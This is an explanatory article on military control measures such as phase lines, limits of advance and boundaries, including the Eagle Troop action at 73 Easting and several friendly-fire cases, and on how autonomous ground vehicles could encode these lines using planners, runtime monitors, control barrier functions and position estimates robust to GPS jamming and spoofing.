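Some officers dislike holding troops at a line because it restrains initiative. Stack replies that this is a complaint about the plan, since a hold lets the force use all its planned firepower at each stage. His example of an attack in which momentum failed is that of the Fife and Forfar Yeomanry, a British tank regiment that the Germans destroyed during Operation Goodwood in 1944. He concedes that commanders sometimes impose too many of these controls to calm their own nerves.

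### People misread the lines too

Soldiers also make these mistakes. US Army training-center observers listed control measures as a weakness in three consecutive six-month periods, from October 1995 to March 1997. In the first period, they found that many leaders and planners did not know the standard symbols well. Many units that used control measures did not follow the official definitions or chose to ignore the lines. Commanders at every level were free to invent their own terms and symbols, which often conflicted with doctrine.

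Later in 1996 the observers added that units scattered checkpoints over the map and then rarely used them. Staffs often left out control measures beyond the objective, so a unit that had taken the objective could not quickly move on. They also improvised some of the missing measures over the radio during the battle.

The observers attributed part of the trouble to a strong wish to leave subordinates flexible. The units had too few control measures to coordinate their fighting and rarely managed to concentrate their force, which poses a problem for the doctrine of using as few control measures as possible. To fix this, the Army treated its manual of terms and symbols as binding and trained staffs on it at their home bases.

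That remedy does not seem to have lasted, at least among the staffs of large formations. The U.S. Army's *FY 23 Mission Command Training in Large-Scale Combat Operation, Key Observations* (2024) describes staffs that used fire lines, which only coordinate shooting, where they needed boundaries or limits of advance. Schoffer and Maness' division did much the same at the National Training Center. In one of the 2023 exercises, missing division boundaries could have let two divisions advance toward each other from opposite directions. The trainers advised staffs to review the definitions until they understood the difference between coordination and control, which a programmer also misses by making every phase line a barrier.

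A timing problem like the one at Amber appeared in the following year's exercises. An intelligence handover line marks where responsibility for gathering information passes from one headquarters to another. According to the Center for Army Lessons Learned's *FY 24 Mission Command Training Program Key Observations* (2025), when divisions drew one, they commonly put it too far ahead for their brigades to keep up. The division's sensors had moved on to deeper targets by the time the brigades arrived, so the brigades met the enemy with outdated information.

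Trainers write these reports to point out what needs fixing. The reports don't give error rates, such as how often units halted at phase lines they should have crossed, and the recent ones concern corps and division staffs in simulated battles. They are still good evidence that the officer who draws a line and the people who receive it can understand it differently.

Autonomous vehicles would probably make such misunderstandings more serious. Soldiers who attended the commander's briefing may know that their company always pauses at Phase Line Amber, even if the manual doesn't require it. An autonomous vehicle that follows the manual would report the crossing and drive on without them.

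## Limits of advance: lines that forbid going farther

The canal beyond the farm is also a phase line, but B Company must stop short of it because the battalion commander has made it the limit of advance, a phase line with a standing order not to cross. A vehicle that applied the ordinary phase-line rule would report crossing the canal and drive on to the far bank, which friendly artillery is about to shell.

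### What may cross the line

*FM 3-90* forbids an attacking unit to advance any of its elements or assets beyond its limit of advance. "Assets" seems to cover equipment as well as soldiers, which would bar a company from sending an empty UGV across. The unit may push its security forces, the small parties that watch for the enemy and give warning, up to the line. It may also use direct and indirect fire beyond the line.

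Suppose B Company has taken the farm, and its limit of advance is the canal 600 meters farther on. Most of the company digs in around the buildings, while two scout UGVs drive to the near bank and watch the far side with their cameras. If enemy tanks gather there, the company can shoot at them or call for mortar fire. If the tanks then retreat, nobody may go after them. The limit stops vehicles from driving past the canal, but they can still observe and fire across it.

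A higher headquarters typically sets the limit, usually along a long feature such as a river or road that crosses the direction of attack beyond the objective. The limit has to be far enough beyond the objective for the unit to defend what it has taken. If the battalion had drawn the line along the farm's back wall, the scout UGVs could not have gone to the canal, and B Company would have had less warning of a counterattack.

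According to the manual, the line is meant to keep attackers from getting so far ahead that supplies and supporting units can't keep up, and to reduce the risk that fire supporting the attack will hit friendly troops. Neither danger is easy to see from the front. A vehicle at the canal might detect only an empty field on the far bank, and its cameras can't show whether artillery is scheduled to fire there.

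Some UGVs start beyond the limit of advance. In Ukraine's "Griffon" tactic, drones drop UGVs behind Russian lines, presumably well past the limit for any troops attacking from the Ukrainian side. An order that used both these UGVs and attacking troops would have to exempt the UGVs from the limit explicitly and tell the gunners where they were.

A limit of advance also prevents a commander from exploiting a successful attack by striking deeper before the enemy can reorganize, or from pursuing an enemy who is running away. The manual therefore advises commanders to use one only if they don't want to do either. They have to decide this before the attack, when they don't know how well it will go.

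### Limits of advance and forward boundaries

According to the manual, a forward boundary is always a limit of advance, presumably because another headquarters is responsible for the ground beyond it. But a limit of advance isn't always a forward boundary. It restricts where a unit may move, but the unit may still be responsible for the ground on the far side.

According to the manual, a limit of advance and a forward boundary should rarely coincide, because a forward boundary restricts supporting fire beyond it. Suppose B Company's forward boundary runs along a ridge two kilometers past the canal. If enemy trucks appear between the canal and the ridge, the company's mortars can fire at them without consulting whoever owns the ground beyond the ridge. If the forward boundary ran along the canal, the company would have to coordinate first, and the trucks might be gone by the time it got an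 answer.

A vehicle would stop at the canal whether it is only a limit of advance or also the forward boundary. If it is only a limit of advance, the headquarters that set the limit can let the vehicle cross without asking a neighbor. If it is also the forward boundary, somebody has to arrange the crossing with the owner of the far bank.

### Eagle Troop at the 70 Easting

A well-documented breach of a limit of advance happened on February 26, 1991, the third day of the American-led ground war to drive Iraqi forces out of Kuwait. The US 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment was moving east through the Iraqi desert ahead of VII Corps. Its job was to find the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, and then let the 1st Infantry Division pass through to attack them. The desert had few features for lines to follow, so headquarters used eastings, the north-south grid lines on a map, which are one kilometer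 apart and numbered from west to east.

Captain H.R. McMaster commanded the regiment's Eagle Troop, which had about 140 soldiers, nine tanks and 12 Bradleys, the tracked armored vehicles that carried its scouts. He drafted the account in *Battle of 73 Easting* just after the ceasefire. *Eagle Troop at the Battle of 73 Easting*, his retelling in The Strategy Bridge 25 years later, explains how the limit moved. The corps commander, General Frederick Franks, first set the regiment's limit at the 60 Easting, then moved it to the 70 Easting because bad weather delayed the 1st Infantry Division.

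In this later version, Eagle Troop at first had a closer limit of its own, at the 67 Easting, and kept to it. The crew of one Bradley stayed at the line and observed a village beyond it. When Iraqi gunners in the village opened fire, the troop fired back across the line, as the rules allow. During this exchange, the troop received permission to advance to the 70 Easting.

McMaster's tank came over a slight rise in a sandstorm at 4:18 p.m., by the early account. His crew saw eight Iraqi tanks dug in on the other side, and the range finder showed 1,420 meters to the first target. The Iraqis had built their defense to catch attackers as they came over the rise, but the storm had hidden the Americans' approach. By 4:22 Eagle Troop's tanks were level with the first Iraqi line, and every Iraqi tank directly in front of them was burning.

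Lieutenant John Gifford, the troop's executive officer, radioed McMaster from a command post vehicle to remind him that the 70 Easting was the limit of advance. The tanks had already passed it. McMaster replied, "I can't stop. We're still in contact. Tell them I'm sorry." The troop fought through a reserve of 17 tanks and halted at 4:40, just short of the 74 Easting and nearly four kilometers beyond its limit. It had taken no casualties.

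### Why McMaster didn't stop

McMaster argues that halting would have wasted the shock of the attack, given Iraqi units farther east time to organize, and made his own vehicles stationary targets. He wanted to finish the battle quickly, while he had the advantage.

The position of the line supports his argument. A limit of advance normally lies beyond the objective, but this one ran through the enemy's front row. About 30 Iraqi tanks, 14 armored personnel carriers and several hundred infantry were waiting along the 70 Easting. The day before, the regiment's intelligence officer had expected the main defenses to be near the 73 Easting, according to a 1991 history by the Army historian Michael Krause for a joint project with DARPA. Had the defenses been there, the limit would have stopped the regiment three kilometers short of them. Instead, obeying the limit meant stopping in the middle of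 an enemy position, beside a minefield.

A limit of advance doesn't restrict fire, so Eagle Troop could have stopped and kept shooting, but it could not count on destroying the reserve from where it was. The sandstorm had cut visibility to between 200 and 1,400 meters, and smoke from the burning vehicles hid the tanks behind them. Thermal sights sometimes reached farther, and a gunner in the neighboring Ghost Troop hit a tank at 3,750 meters that evening. Stopping might have worked in clear weather. The Department of Defense's *TAB H*, a review of friendly-fire incidents in the war, puts the maximum effective range of Iraq's best tank at 1,800 meters and says American tanks routinely made kills at twice that distance.

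McMaster seems to have been right about the enemy farther east. The Strategy Bridge article reports that the Iraqi commander ordered his reserve to form a second defensive line, but Eagle Troop reached the tanks as they began to move. McMaster had not yet seen this reserve when he refused to stop.

He writes less about the risk to the corps. Franks had ordered the regiment not to become decisively engaged, meaning so committed to a fight that it could not break off. According to DARPA's history, this order still stood. If the Iraqis had trapped Eagle Troop beyond its limit, the regiment might have had to commit more troops to rescue it, just when Franks needed the regiment free to let the 1st Infantry Division pass through. Iron Troop, on Eagle's right, attacked the same Iraqi defenses about half an hour later. According to its own report, once it had committed itself, it could not call for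 reinforcements or pull out.

### Who had to know

Eagle Troop was now where other American units did not expect it, and several people worked to keep it safe. Gifford explained the situation by radio to the headquarters of the squadron, the next unit above the troop. The squadron's operations officer, Major Douglas Macgregor, was driving with Eagle Troop's tanks and understood why they were still moving. But the corps had set the limit, and McMaster's account records no reply from the regiment or the corps.

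The troop's artillery officer had called for shells ahead of the advance. McMaster canceled them moments later because his tanks were moving so fast that they might have driven into the shellfire. But he could cancel only his own troop's request, and the regiment had wanted Apache attack helicopters to hit suspected Iraqi positions on the 73 Easting that day, as well as artillery farther east. According to DARPA's history, bad weather stopped the mission against the 73 Easting. The Apaches attacked the artillery at about 4:30 and took a different route home to avoid flying over the units fighting around the 73 Easting.

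Eagle Troop and Iron Troop also risked firing on each other. Iron's squadron didn't know that Eagle had met the enemy, and it had ordered Iron to halt, which left Iron more than five kilometers behind. When Iron started forward again, its gunners could have mistaken the vehicles ahead for Iraqis, so Eagle's leaders called on Iron's radio net to say the vehicles were friendly. Later, with the gap still over three kilometers, one of McMaster's platoon leaders told Eagle not to fire to the right of a compass bearing about 30 degrees south of due east, to avoid hitting Iron.

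McMaster crossed his limit of advance but kept to his southern boundary. The assault had carried his troop to that boundary, where the neighboring squadron's ground began, so he used satellite navigation to steer northeast. He doesn't explain why he treated the two lines differently, but the risks of crossing them were not the same. Iron Troop would soon be advancing and shooting south of the boundary, while the troops directly ahead of him were Iraqi.

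The troop stopped at another line, beyond which American artillery and aircraft could strike without coordinating with anyone. That evening a captured Iraqi major asked the Americans to fetch his wounded men, who lay more than a kilometer to the east. McMaster had gone nearly four kilometers past his limit of advance during the fight, but he refused to send a party past this line because it was too dangerous.

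If a UGV crossed a limit of advance for a good reason, somebody would still have to work out which artillery missions to cancel and which neighboring units might shoot at it. Software could send the vehicle's position to headquarters in a second, but it would also need that information, which a list of the line's coordinates would not contain.

### How far to trust the story

McMaster is describing his own success as commander, but he went back to the battlefield, talked to his soldiers and checked the troop's log before correcting his first draft.

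Krause's history is the closest to an independent account. In April 1991 his team collected logs and radio recordings, interviewed soldiers of all ranks, and walked the ground with the three troop commanders. Army engineers had used satellite positioning to map the wrecked vehicles. The history confirms that the limit was the 70 Easting, that Gifford gave the reminder, and that McMaster apologized and kept going. It adds that Macgregor heard the exchange and fully agreed. But much of its account of Eagle Troop's fight is in McMaster's own words, which makes it a weaker check than the extent of the research suggests.

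The accounts differ on details. In DARPA's history, the troop met the tanks at 4:07 and halted at 4:30, just beyond the 73 Easting. In *How the Battle of 73 Easting Was Won*, published in The National Interest, a member of the troop recalls that McMaster was within a couple of hundred yards of the enemy, far closer than the 1,420 meters on the range finder.

The accounts also differ on the radio message, which matters more. In Krause's version, McMaster tells headquarters that he is "advancing to the 73 Easting," a phrase in neither of McMaster's own accounts. If he did say this, he gave headquarters a new line to plan around, whereas "I can't stop" would have left them unsure how far he meant to go.

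Krause notes that luck also helped. Earlier air attacks had made the Iraqi crews reluctant to sit in their tanks, and many could not get back in before the Americans reached them. If the crews had been ready, McMaster's decision might have looked reckless.

Ghost Troop had a harder time to the north. It too ended up around the 73 Easting, past the limit that Franks had given the regiment. It had moved east so quickly that there were no friendly troops on its northern flank, and Iraqi tanks and infantry attacked it for hours. A shell killed Sergeant Nels Moller in his Bradley. By the end Ghost Troop was very short of ammunition, and the squadron had to send its tank company forward so that Ghost could resupply. This looks like the overextension that a limit of advance should prevent, but neither McMaster nor Krause blames the losses on crossing the line, and the Iraqis might have attacked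 Ghost Troop just as hard at the 70 Easting.

### When friendly gunners don't know

Other units suffered heavily that day and night because they were where their own side didn't expect them. These cases involved boundaries or units that got ahead of their neighbors, rather than limits of advance, but the danger from friendly fire was the same.

On the afternoon of February 26, a cavalry troop was protecting the right flank of the 3rd Armored Division, north of Ghost Troop. The brigade beside it was moving in a wedge, with its center in front. The cavalry kept level with the center, which put it ahead of the tank battalion on the brigade's right. The U.S. Army's *Investigation of the Circumstances Surrounding the Combat Damage* (1998) found that the cavalry had asked for a strip three kilometers wide and the brigade had offered one kilometer. The troop was still squeezing into the narrower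 strip when it met the enemy.

Although the two units had been meeting at contact points along the way, a brigade officer told U.S. Army investigators that he had not known where the cavalry ahead of him was. The Army's *Investigation of Possible Fratricide by 3D Armored Div Units* (1998) also describes the tank battalion coming up behind the cavalry and shooting in visibility of 300 to 1,000 meters. One of the cavalrymen asked the tank commanders to stop. According to the Department of Defense, rounds from American tanks hit three of the troop's Bradleys and killed two soldiers.

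Another crossing ended much worse than Eagle Troop's. At about 2:30 the next morning, part of another regiment, the 3rd Armored Cavalry, crossed the boundary between two corps on its way to attack an airfield. According to *Operation Desert Storm* (1995), a report by GAO, the investigative agency of the US Congress, the troops found five American engineers waiting beside a broken-down ammunition carrier just over a kilometer south of the boundary. They mistook the engineers for Iraqis and opened fire, killing Corporal Douglas Lance Fielder and wounding Sergeant James Napier.

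McMaster knew he had crossed a line and told people. The commanders of the 3rd Armored Cavalry had not worked out where their units were, although their troop commanders had satellite receivers accurate to about 16 meters. They had also been warned the evening before, when the regiment asked the division south of the boundary for a five-kilometer buffer zone around the airfield so that it could use artillery there. The division refused because its supply units were in the area, and it added that its troops had already passed through and there was no enemy there.

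The fatal shots came more than seven minutes after the first ones. For part of that time, the engineers' lieutenant was radioing his own division, trying to get someone to stop the shooting.

The squadron's orders contributed to the problem. They gave the 50 east-west grid line as the southern boundary, but the last two of the six checkpoints on the route were south of it, one by 1.6 kilometers and the other by 7. A driver who followed the checkpoints exactly would have crossed the boundary, and so would a simple waypoint-following UGV, unless someone had first compared its route with the overlay.

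## Turning a line on a map into a rule a vehicle can follow

B Company's overlay shows the southern edge of the wood, Phase Line Amber and the canal as three similar lines, but a vehicle must act differently at each. Its software needs a data record for every line, a test of which side the vehicle is on, and a planner that picks routes over permitted ground. It also needs a separate monitor that can brake the vehicle if the planner makes a mistake. Engineers have built all these parts, but rarely for military lines.

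### From a drawing to a data record

When an officer draws a line on a screen, the software stores a list of points and joins them with straight segments. The points look more exact than they are. A pen line half a millimeter wide on a 1:50,000 paper map covers a strip of ground 25 meters wide, and an officer who copies it onto a screen has to pick a position within that strip. If the line follows the edge of a wood, the officer also has to place enough points to trace its bends, because the software has only those points, while a soldier there can see where the trees stop.

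The record also needs facts that the coordinates don't contain. For the farm attack, it might look like this:

| Field | Edge of the wood | Phase Line Amber | Canal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Boundary | Phase line | Limit of advance |
| Side open to B Company | South | Both | West |
| Drawn by | Battalion | Battalion | Battalion |
| Responsible for the far side | A Company | B Company | B Company |
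| In force | From the evening before | From 06:00 | From 06:00 until lifted |
| On reaching it | Stop and ask A Company | Report and continue | Stop |

Some of the instructions in the last row may come only from the written order, so one option is to have a language model read the order and fill in the table. *Towards AI-Assisted Generation of Military Training Scenarios* (2025) describes a similar job in which language models that had only a text description of the ground often confused directions and misread the layout. The developers switched to simplified map images, which showed the phase lines and obstacles. Newer models may do better, but an officer should still check the table before a vehicle loads it.

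### Which side of the line

To check whether a vehicle is inside a closed shape, software can extend a ray from the vehicle in any direction and count the edges the ray crosses. The vehicle is inside if the count is odd and outside if it is even. The software then measures the distance to the nearest edge and makes it positive inside the shape and negative outside. Yu and Scheidegger (2025), in *PCARNN–DCBF*, use this signed distance to keep simulated cars inside a polygon.

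The canal isn't a closed shape, so somebody has to define which side counts as inside. The order of its points can determine this. Georgia Tech Mobile Robot Laboratory's *User Manual for MissionLab version 7.0* (2006), which documents an early system for controlling teams of robots, specifies that friendly forces are on the right of the line of departure as one travels from its first point to its last. If the same rule applied to the canal, an officer would have to enter its points from north to south. Entering them from south to north would make the far bank the friendly side, though the line would look the same on the screen.

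A vehicle could also drive around the end of an open line, so the lateral boundaries should meet the limit of advance. The software can then calculate the vehicle's distance to each line and act on the shortest, while keeping the lines as separate records so that it can identify which one the vehicle is approaching.

The vehicle has to measure its distance to the line from whichever part will cross first. If the satellite antenna is in the middle of a UGV three meters long, the front bumper reaches the line while the antenna is still 1.5 meters short of it.

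### Planning a route on permitted ground

Many planners divide the map into a grid of cells and search for the chain of neighboring cells from start to goal with the lowest total penalty. *ARGUS* (Soares and Grilo, 2025) describes such a planner for military UGVs. The planner uses square cells, 25 meters wide for example, and links two neighboring cells only if no fixed obstacle lies between them.

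A programmer could add the canal to such a planner by deleting every link that crosses it. The planner could then never produce a route across the canal, which would make the limit of advance a hard constraint. Alternatively, the programmer could keep the links and give them a high weight. The limit would then be a soft constraint, and the planner would send a vehicle over the canal whenever every other route had a higher total weight.

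ARGUS takes terrain, obstacles, likely enemy positions and the commander's priorities as inputs, but not control measures, though one of its results suggests that it could use them. Soares and Grilo had it plan routes across 30 square kilometers of a Portuguese training area with simulated threats. The fastest route covered 4.45 kilometers in just under 20 minutes, with almost no chance of survival. The safest covered 13.17 kilometers in more than two hours, with a 36 percent chance of survival, and followed the perimeter of the area to avoid the dangerous middle.

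A planner that allows detours for safety will often send vehicles toward the edge of their unit's area. If the boundary isn't in its data, the planner has no basis for keeping them from crossing it.

ARGUS can also repair a route when a new threat or obstacle appears, by recalculating only the affected stretch. A UGV would need this ability at the bog. The new stretch would need its own check against the overlay, because the officer who approved the original route would not have seen it.

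### A monitor that can brake

Planners are large programs that sometimes fail. Yu and Scheidegger list other reasons a vehicle might leave its permitted area, including drifting position estimates, outdated maps and false commands from an attacker. To guard against some of these problems, engineers add a runtime monitor, a separate program that checks the vehicle's motion many times a second and can override the planner. The monitor works from the line, the vehicle's position and speed, and how quickly the vehicle can stop. It can be much simpler than the planner because it doesn't need the vehicle's destination.

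A monitor that can catch a bad route still can't detect an error in the line itself. If the planner and the monitor both load an old overlay, the monitor will hold the vehicle at a limit that headquarters has since moved.

Yu and Scheidegger recommend that a single controller on the vehicle have sole command of the brakes and steering. An outside service may send a new line or request a stop, but the onboard controller must check the message before acting on it. For a military vehicle, this should make it harder for someone who breaks into the radio link to drive the vehicle across a boundary.

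The monitor has to act before the vehicle reaches the line. Suppose a UGV is driving straight at the canal at 5 meters per second, or 18 kilometers an hour. The monitor and brakes take half a second to respond, and the brakes then slow the vehicle by 2 meters per second every second (2 m/s²). The stopping distance is

speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking)

= 5 × 0.5 + 25 ÷ 4

= 2.5 + 6.25 = 8.75 meters.

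The monitor has to act when the vehicle is at least 8.75 meters short of the line, plus a margin for error in the vehicle's position. If it acted only when the vehicle reached the line, the vehicle would end up in the canal.

The second term grows with the square of speed, so at 10 meters per second the same vehicle needs 5 + 25 = 30 meters. A 10 percent downhill slope cuts this vehicle's braking by about half, which increases its stopping distance at 5 meters per second from 8.75 to about 15 meters. A fixed buffer of 10 meters would be enough at that speed on flat ground but not on the slope.

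### The barrier condition

Hard braking at the last moment is unpleasant for a wounded soldier on a UGV. A control barrier function is a mathematical tool that can slow the vehicle gradually instead. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) explains the theory.

Let x stand for the vehicle's state, meaning its position, speed and heading, and let h(x) be its distance inside the line. The rule is that h(x) must stay at or above zero. To guarantee this, the vehicle must always have some command u available for which

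ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

Here u is a command such as a speed or a braking force. ḣ, read "h-dot," is the rate at which h changes, so it is negative when the vehicle is approaching the line. The engineer chooses the function α, which must equal zero when h is zero and increase as h increases. The vehicle may approach the line, but it must do so more slowly the closer it gets.

Suppose the engineer chooses α(h) = 0.4h and the vehicle is driving straight at the canal. The condition then limits its speed, in meters per second, to 0.4 times its distance from the line in meters. The limit is 5 meters per second at 12.5 meters from the line, 2 meters per second at 5 meters, 0.4 meters per second at 1 meter, and zero at the line. If the vehicle is driving along the bank, h isn't changing and the condition doesn't slow it.

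Some earlier versions of the theory required ḣ to be at least zero everywhere, according to Ames and colleagues. A vehicle following those versions could never move closer to the canal, even from a kilometer away. The function α removes this restriction.

The monitor can use the condition to filter the planner's commands. It passes a command unchanged if the command satisfies the condition, and otherwise substitutes the closest command that does. For example, if the planner commands 5 meters per second when the vehicle is 5 meters from the canal, the monitor reduces the speed to 2 meters per second.

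This example assumes that the vehicle can change speed as fast as the rule requires. At 5 meters per second, the rule requires braking at 0.4 × 5 = 2 m/s², which is the most the brakes can deliver. At 10 meters per second, the rule doesn't take effect until the vehicle is 25 meters from the line, and then it requires 4 m/s². The vehicle needs 30 meters to stop, so it crosses the line by 5 meters even though the monitor applied the formula correctly.

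Ames and colleagues offer a way to account for limited braking. The engineer picks an emergency maneuver, such as hard braking, and defines h as the smallest distance to the line that the vehicle would reach if it began the maneuver now. For a vehicle driving straight at the line, the new h is the distance minus the stopping distance. At 25 meters and 10 meters per second, h is 25 − 30 = −5, so the vehicle would cross the line by 5 meters even if it began braking now. At the same distance and 5 meters per second, h is 25 − 8.75 = 16.25, so the vehicle can continue.

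All these formulas take the vehicle's position as known. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) adapts barrier functions to systems that can only estimate their state.

The condition also makes a vehicle that has crossed the line drive back, which a commander might not want. Once the vehicle is across, h is negative and the right-hand side of the condition is positive, so h has to increase. Engineers usually consider this an advantage because it corrects small errors. But a UGV that has strayed in front of A Company's gunners might be safer standing still while somebody radios them than driving back unannounced. The engineer has to decide whether the barrier rule still applies after a crossing.

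### Tests on a fighter and on simulated cars

The best evidence that such monitors work on full-size machines comes from a modified F-16 fighter. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*. Their software repeatedly predicts what would happen if it took over and flew a preset recovery maneuver. The pilot has full control as long as the recovery would stay well within the limits. As the margin shrinks, the software blends more of the recovery commands into the pilot's own.

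The team ran 14 test scenarios over five flights, with limits on altitude, acceleration and position (a geofence). The pilots tried to break the limits, and the software stopped them every time.

Fourteen scenarios are too few to estimate a low failure rate. The F-16's handling is also far better documented than a UGV's grip on wet clay. But a UGV can recover more simply than a fighter, because it can stop, and once parked inside its line it will stay there.

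Yu and Scheidegger tested their geofence on two simulated cars, with less success. They scored containment from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect. Their best version scored 0.935 on an electric Audi and intervened in 6.6 percent of the cases where it should have left the car alone. Versions that used standard simplified equations for the car's motion scored between 0.84 and 0.90.

The same software scored only 0.603 on the Audi when it could brake but not steer. A simpler trigger, based on the time left before the car reached the line, scored 0.794 with brakes alone. A monitor that can only brake is easier to build and test, but these results suggest that it performs considerably worse than one that can also steer. Steering should help most at a boundary beside the route, where a slight turn can keep the vehicle from crossing without stopping it.

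A score of 0.935 is good for a research prototype but too low for a rule that a vehicle must never break. Yu and Scheidegger also warn that tires, shifting weight and slippery surfaces can affect a real vehicle more than their simulation accounts for. They plan to test a physical vehicle in winter conditions next.

### Different code for each line

A limit of advance fits the barrier condition most easily because it constrains the vehicle's position. To apply it, the software needs only the vehicle's current position and motion. The rule doesn't depend on the time or the route the vehicle took, and it stays the same unless headquarters changes it.

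The vehicle has to keep a record of which phase lines it has already crossed. When it first crosses Phase Line Amber, it should report and move on to the next step of its task. If it then swerves back over the line to avoid a crater and crosses again, it shouldn't send a second report or repeat the step. Programmers handle this with a state machine, which is a list of states the vehicle can be in and the events that move it from one to another. For the mine-clearing vehicle, "approach Amber" might be one state and "drive to the mines" the next, with the first crossing as the event that moves it between them.

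If the order says "hold until released," the programmer adds a state between those two. In this state, Amber is a temporary position constraint, and the monitor keeps the vehicle on the near side of the road. The release message ends the state and removes the constraint. If the programmer had entered Amber as a permanent constraint, the message would have no effect.

A boundary is a position constraint that the neighbor can lift. If A Company has given temporary permission, the software measures h from the far edge of the ground the permission covers. Otherwise it measures h from the boundary.

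A time limit on a permission can make the condition impossible to meet. Suppose A Company lets a UGV use the wood until 07:20, and at 07:20 the UGV is still 150 meters inside. The value of h drops at once from a positive number to −150. With α(h) = 0.4h, the condition now requires the vehicle to return toward the boundary at 60 meters per second (216 kilometers an hour), which no UGV can do. Driving out of the far side of the wood might also be quicker. Before the vehicle enters, the planner should check that it can get through in time, and the permission should specify what the vehicle does if it is late.

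### What MissionLab did with its overlays

Georgia Tech tried to combine robots and military overlays in its MissionLab software, which it developed from the 1990s with DARPA funding. An operator could build a mission for a team of robots, test it in simulation and then run it on real ones. A text file written in MissionLab's own Overlay Description Language held the overlay.

The file included a list of control measures. Section 3.7 of the manual includes the boundary, the phase line, the line of departure, the axis of advance and the passage point, along with assembly areas, attack positions, battle positions and objectives. It also has indoor features such as walls and doors, but no limit of advance. A boundary entry consisted of a name and coordinates, with no field for the units on either side or the times when the boundary applied.

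The software mostly just displayed these lines. According to the manual, the language describes the environment "for display" on the operator's console. Robots did avoid walls as obstacles, but the manual describes no similar effect for boundaries or phase lines, so a robot could apparently have driven across either without reacting.

Robots used some control measures as destinations. An operator could order a unit to move to an objective by name, and the software looked up the objective's location. If the destination was a line, the software used the line's center point, so a unit ordered to a phase line would have gathered in the middle of it.

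MissionLab's designers evidently intended phase lines to do more than they did. An operator could give a time for reaching one, but the robots ignored it. The manual's sample mission includes a command to pass Phase Line Gamma, but that command is missing from the manual's list of commands.

The system handled waiting better. After a unit occupied a position, the console normally asked the operator to press "Proceed" before the mission continued. The operator could instead set a time limit, after which the robots went on without confirmation. In the sample mission, the unit waits 20 seconds in an attack position. This is a "hold until released" order with a fallback in case nobody responds, but the designers attached it to a position rather than a line.

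MissionLab also used state machines of the kind that a phase line needs. *Multiagent Mission Specification and Execution*, by MacKenzie, Arkin and Cameron, explains them with a robot that looks for soda cans, picks one up when it sees it, and then looks for a recycling basket. The paper also describes a simulated military mission in which four scout robots set off in line, formed a column to pass through a gap in the friendly front, advanced in a wedge and ended in a diamond on the objective. The destinations were explicit coordinates, so no robot had to recognize a control measure. A DARPA demonstration later used MissionLab with two automated off-road vehicles on scouting tasks.

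A follow-on project for urban warfare kept the overlay separate from the driving software. In *Tactical Mobile Robot Mission Specification and Execution*, Arkin, Collins and Endo describe an operator's console that loaded the overlay files, while each robot ran its own set of compiled behaviors. The behaviors they list include following waypoints, avoiding obstacles and hiding from enemies, but not staying within a boundary. An operator who saw a robot approaching a boundary on the screen could intervene, as long as the radio link held.

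### Data standards and current vehicles

Today's command software can label each line with a code from MIL-STD-2525, the US standard for military symbols. The standard gives the boundary, the phase line and the limit of advance separate codes, so a program can tell them apart without interpreting the drawing. A programmer still has to decide what a vehicle does when it reaches each type of line.

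C2SIM is a standard format for sending orders and reports between command systems and simulations. The Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization developed it to replace two older formats, and its development includes work on an extension for maneuver warfare. *C2SIM Operationalization Extended to Autonomous Systems* describes a NATO effort to bring the format into use among allies. A related robotics project extended it to messages between people and real or simulated robots.

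With a common format, a headquarters could send the canal's coordinates to UGVs from several manufacturers in a single message, but the UGVs might still behave differently when they arrived. If one manufacturer treats every phase line as a barrier and another doesn't, the first manufacturer's vehicles will stop at Amber while the second's drive on.

Recent field trials have tested other abilities. Defense Advancement's *Autonomous Tactical Vehicles Deployed for Live Mission Trials* reports that soldiers testing software from the American company Overland AI in 2025 took less than three minutes to plan two simultaneous missions, with more than 20 checkpoints and five tasks per vehicle. Some also gave vehicles new tasks mid-mission in response to enemy activity. Overland AI told Military Aerospace that two of its vehicles got past berms, anti-vehicle ditches and minefields at a 2026 exercise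 in Morocco (*Overland AI demonstrates autonomous maneuver and battlefield networking in joint military exercise*).

No published field test seems to have measured how often an autonomous ground vehicle stops at a limit of advance, reports correctly at a phase line, or waits at a boundary for the neighboring unit's consent. Its error rate therefore can't be compared with that of human drivers.

The trial of ARGUS at a Portuguese Army exercise in 2025 shows how a line on a map can be left out of the data sent to a vehicle even when the software works as designed. Soares and Grilo exported a planned route as a waypoint file and loaded it into the control software of a remotely operated UGV. The transfer proved that the two programs were compatible, but a list of waypoints contains only the route. Even if a planner had drawn that route to stay south of A Company's wood, the list would not include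 the reason, and the operator or the vehicle could cross the boundary at the first detour.

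## Knowing which side of the line the vehicle is on

Doctrine puts lines on recognizable features, such as canals, so that a platoon leader can find them by sight. Even a leader who has misread the map will probably stop at the water. An autonomous vehicle usually relies on its estimated coordinates instead. If those coordinates are off by 50 meters, its calculated distance to the canal can be off by as much, and the runtime monitor will brake in the wrong place.

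No single instrument gives a good position everywhere. The National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) described an unmanned ground vehicle that combined satellite navigation, inertial sensors and wheel measurements, because the surroundings change too much and maps are too inaccurate to rely on one method. Vehicles still combine these measurements, and many add cameras and laser scanners. The program that combines them, often a Kalman filter, gives more weight to measurements with smaller expected errors. In the simplest case, the weight is proportional to 1 ÷ error². If the expected error is 30 meters for the position from the inertial sensors and wheels and 3 meters for the satellite position, the satellite position gets about 99 percent of the weight.

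### Satellite navigation, jamming and spoofing

A satellite receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of radio signals from at least four satellites. The error doesn't grow with the distance driven, and in the open it is usually a few meters. Trees increase the error. *BEV-Patch-PF* (Lee, Quattrociocchi and colleagues, 2025) reports GPS errors of 3.6 to 8.2 meters on four routes with tree cover and deep shadow.

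Satellite navigation signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so an enemy can jam them by transmitting on the same frequency. The software can usually detect jamming because the receiver stops producing positions. Spoofing, in which the enemy broadcasts imitation signals, is harder to detect because the receiver calculates a false position that looks normal.

Software can check a satellite position against the inertial sensors and wheels. If the position jumps 200 meters in a second, something is wrong. But if the enemy jams the satellite signal while the vehicle drives 3 kilometers, the vehicle's own estimate may be off by 30 meters. If the enemy then switches to spoofing, the software has little basis for rejecting a false position within those 30 meters, and the filter will give it 99 percent of the weight. The vehicle could then cross a boundary while reporting that it was still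 inside.

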